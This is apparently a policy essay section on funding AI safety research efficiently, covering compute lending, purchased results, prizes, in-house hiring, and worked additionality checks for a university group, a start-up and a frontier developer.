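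### Spending that avoids the question

Governments can support AI research without asking any applicant what it would have done. The counterfactual problem then moves somewhere else.

A public authority that owns a computer can lend out unused hours for little more than the price of electricity, so deadweight hardly matters while the machine has spare capacity. It does matter once the machine is full. It also matters when the authority buys chips during a shortage, because some of them would otherwise have gone to private buyers, and national capacity therefore grows by less than the size of the new machine.

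Instead of subsidising a laboratory's safety programme, an authority could buy specific results, such as a published test of three named models for £300,000. It would then need to know only whether the result is worth the price. A payment at the market price probably isn't a subsidy. Middleton and colleagues describe a Court of Appeal ruling that £120m of property loans in Greater Manchester were not a subsidy because they were on market terms. But a laboratory could sell a test it had already run or was about to publish, so the authority should ask for a test that doesn't yet exist, or pay a lower price for publication alone.

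A prize of £1m for a reliable way to detect sabotage costs nothing if nobody finds one. But the most likely winner is a laboratory that was already close, so the prize may pay for work that was nearly finished. Prizes also exclude groups that can't fund the research upfront. The extra effort a prize prompts comes from the other entrants. The authority never sees what they spend, and some of them will duplicate each other's work.

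The government can employ researchers directly at AISI, so no applicant has a reason to exaggerate their need for funding. How much safety research this adds depends on where the researchers come from. If AISI hires ten people, six of them from safety groups that cannot replace them, it adds only four people's worth of safety research. It adds more if those groups can fill the posts with people from other fields. In-house research is most clearly additional when companies would not do the work or could not be trusted to do it, such as testing a developer's model and reporting its faults.

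### Checks for three applicants

The first applicant is **a university group that asks for 10,000 GPU hours**, worth perhaps £30,000. By the rough estimates given earlier, 60% of such work would not happen without a grant. A check with the original pass rates would gain £30,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about £2,200, so an elaborate check would cost more than it gains. A full research application of the kind Pollitt and colleagues studied would use up four-fifths of the award's value.

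Each group that applies should list its current grants, its pending bids and the machines it can already use. An official could read the list and call one other funder in two hours, for less than £100. If the experiment can stop and restart, the authority can also offer older or interruptible machines, which deter groups that have access to something better. It should not ask for budgets or a funding-gap calculation, because neither would show whether another funder would pay. If too many good groups apply, a lottery costs little and lets the authority measure later what the awards achieved.

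**A start-up that asks for £400,000 of cloud credits** deserves more attention. Only about 30% of such work is additional, and the check is worth up to £25,200 per applicant. If assessors were much worse at telling additional work from the rest, with a gap of ten percentage points between the pass rates instead of 30, the check would still be worth £8,400.

Officials should ask shortlisted start-ups for recent cloud bills, any reserved capacity, their bank balance and their latest investor presentation, and look for similar firms that have run similar tests with their own money. For each applicant, two officials working three days each would cost about £1,500, the start-up might spend £1,000 finding the documents, and a two-week delay would cost about £4,000. The total of about £6,500 is only a little below £8,400, so officials should finish each check within two weeks.

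The last case is **a frontier developer that asks for £10m** for safety research. Officials should first read the developer's published safety framework and the laws that bind it, then strike from the proposal any test the developer already has to run. This takes a few days and removes the work least likely to need a grant.

For the rest, suppose the earlier estimate of 40% holds and the authority could instead spend the £10m on equally valuable university projects that are 60% additional. An ordinary check with the original pass rates would be useless, because a pass would raise the chance that the developer needs the grant only from 40% to 50%, and the universities would still be the better choice. The authority needs a check that can change its decision. If assessors could pass 90% of the developers that need a grant and only 20% of the others, a developer that passed would have a 75%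 chance of needing it. The developer would pass 48% of the time, and funding it would then add an average of £1.5m more than funding the universities, so the check would be worth £720,000 on average.

A check that good would need several versions of the research roadmap, records of how the developer allocates its computing, and specialists who can read both. If the specialists cost £200,000 and took six weeks, the delay would cost about £210,000 more on average, leaving a gain of roughly £310,000. The grant should also require the developer to keep up its own safety share, since no later comparison can show what one award did for one company. Because £10m is below the £25m threshold, the law would not normally require an independent review, so the authority would have to arrange its own.

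If the developer won't open those records, the authority should refuse the grant and offer to buy a defined result instead. The exception is research that only the developer can do, because it needs access to an unreleased model. If that research is worth twice as much per pound as the universities' work, a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen without the grant gives a better expected return than the universities' 60% chance, so the authority can reasonably pay for it without being sure.
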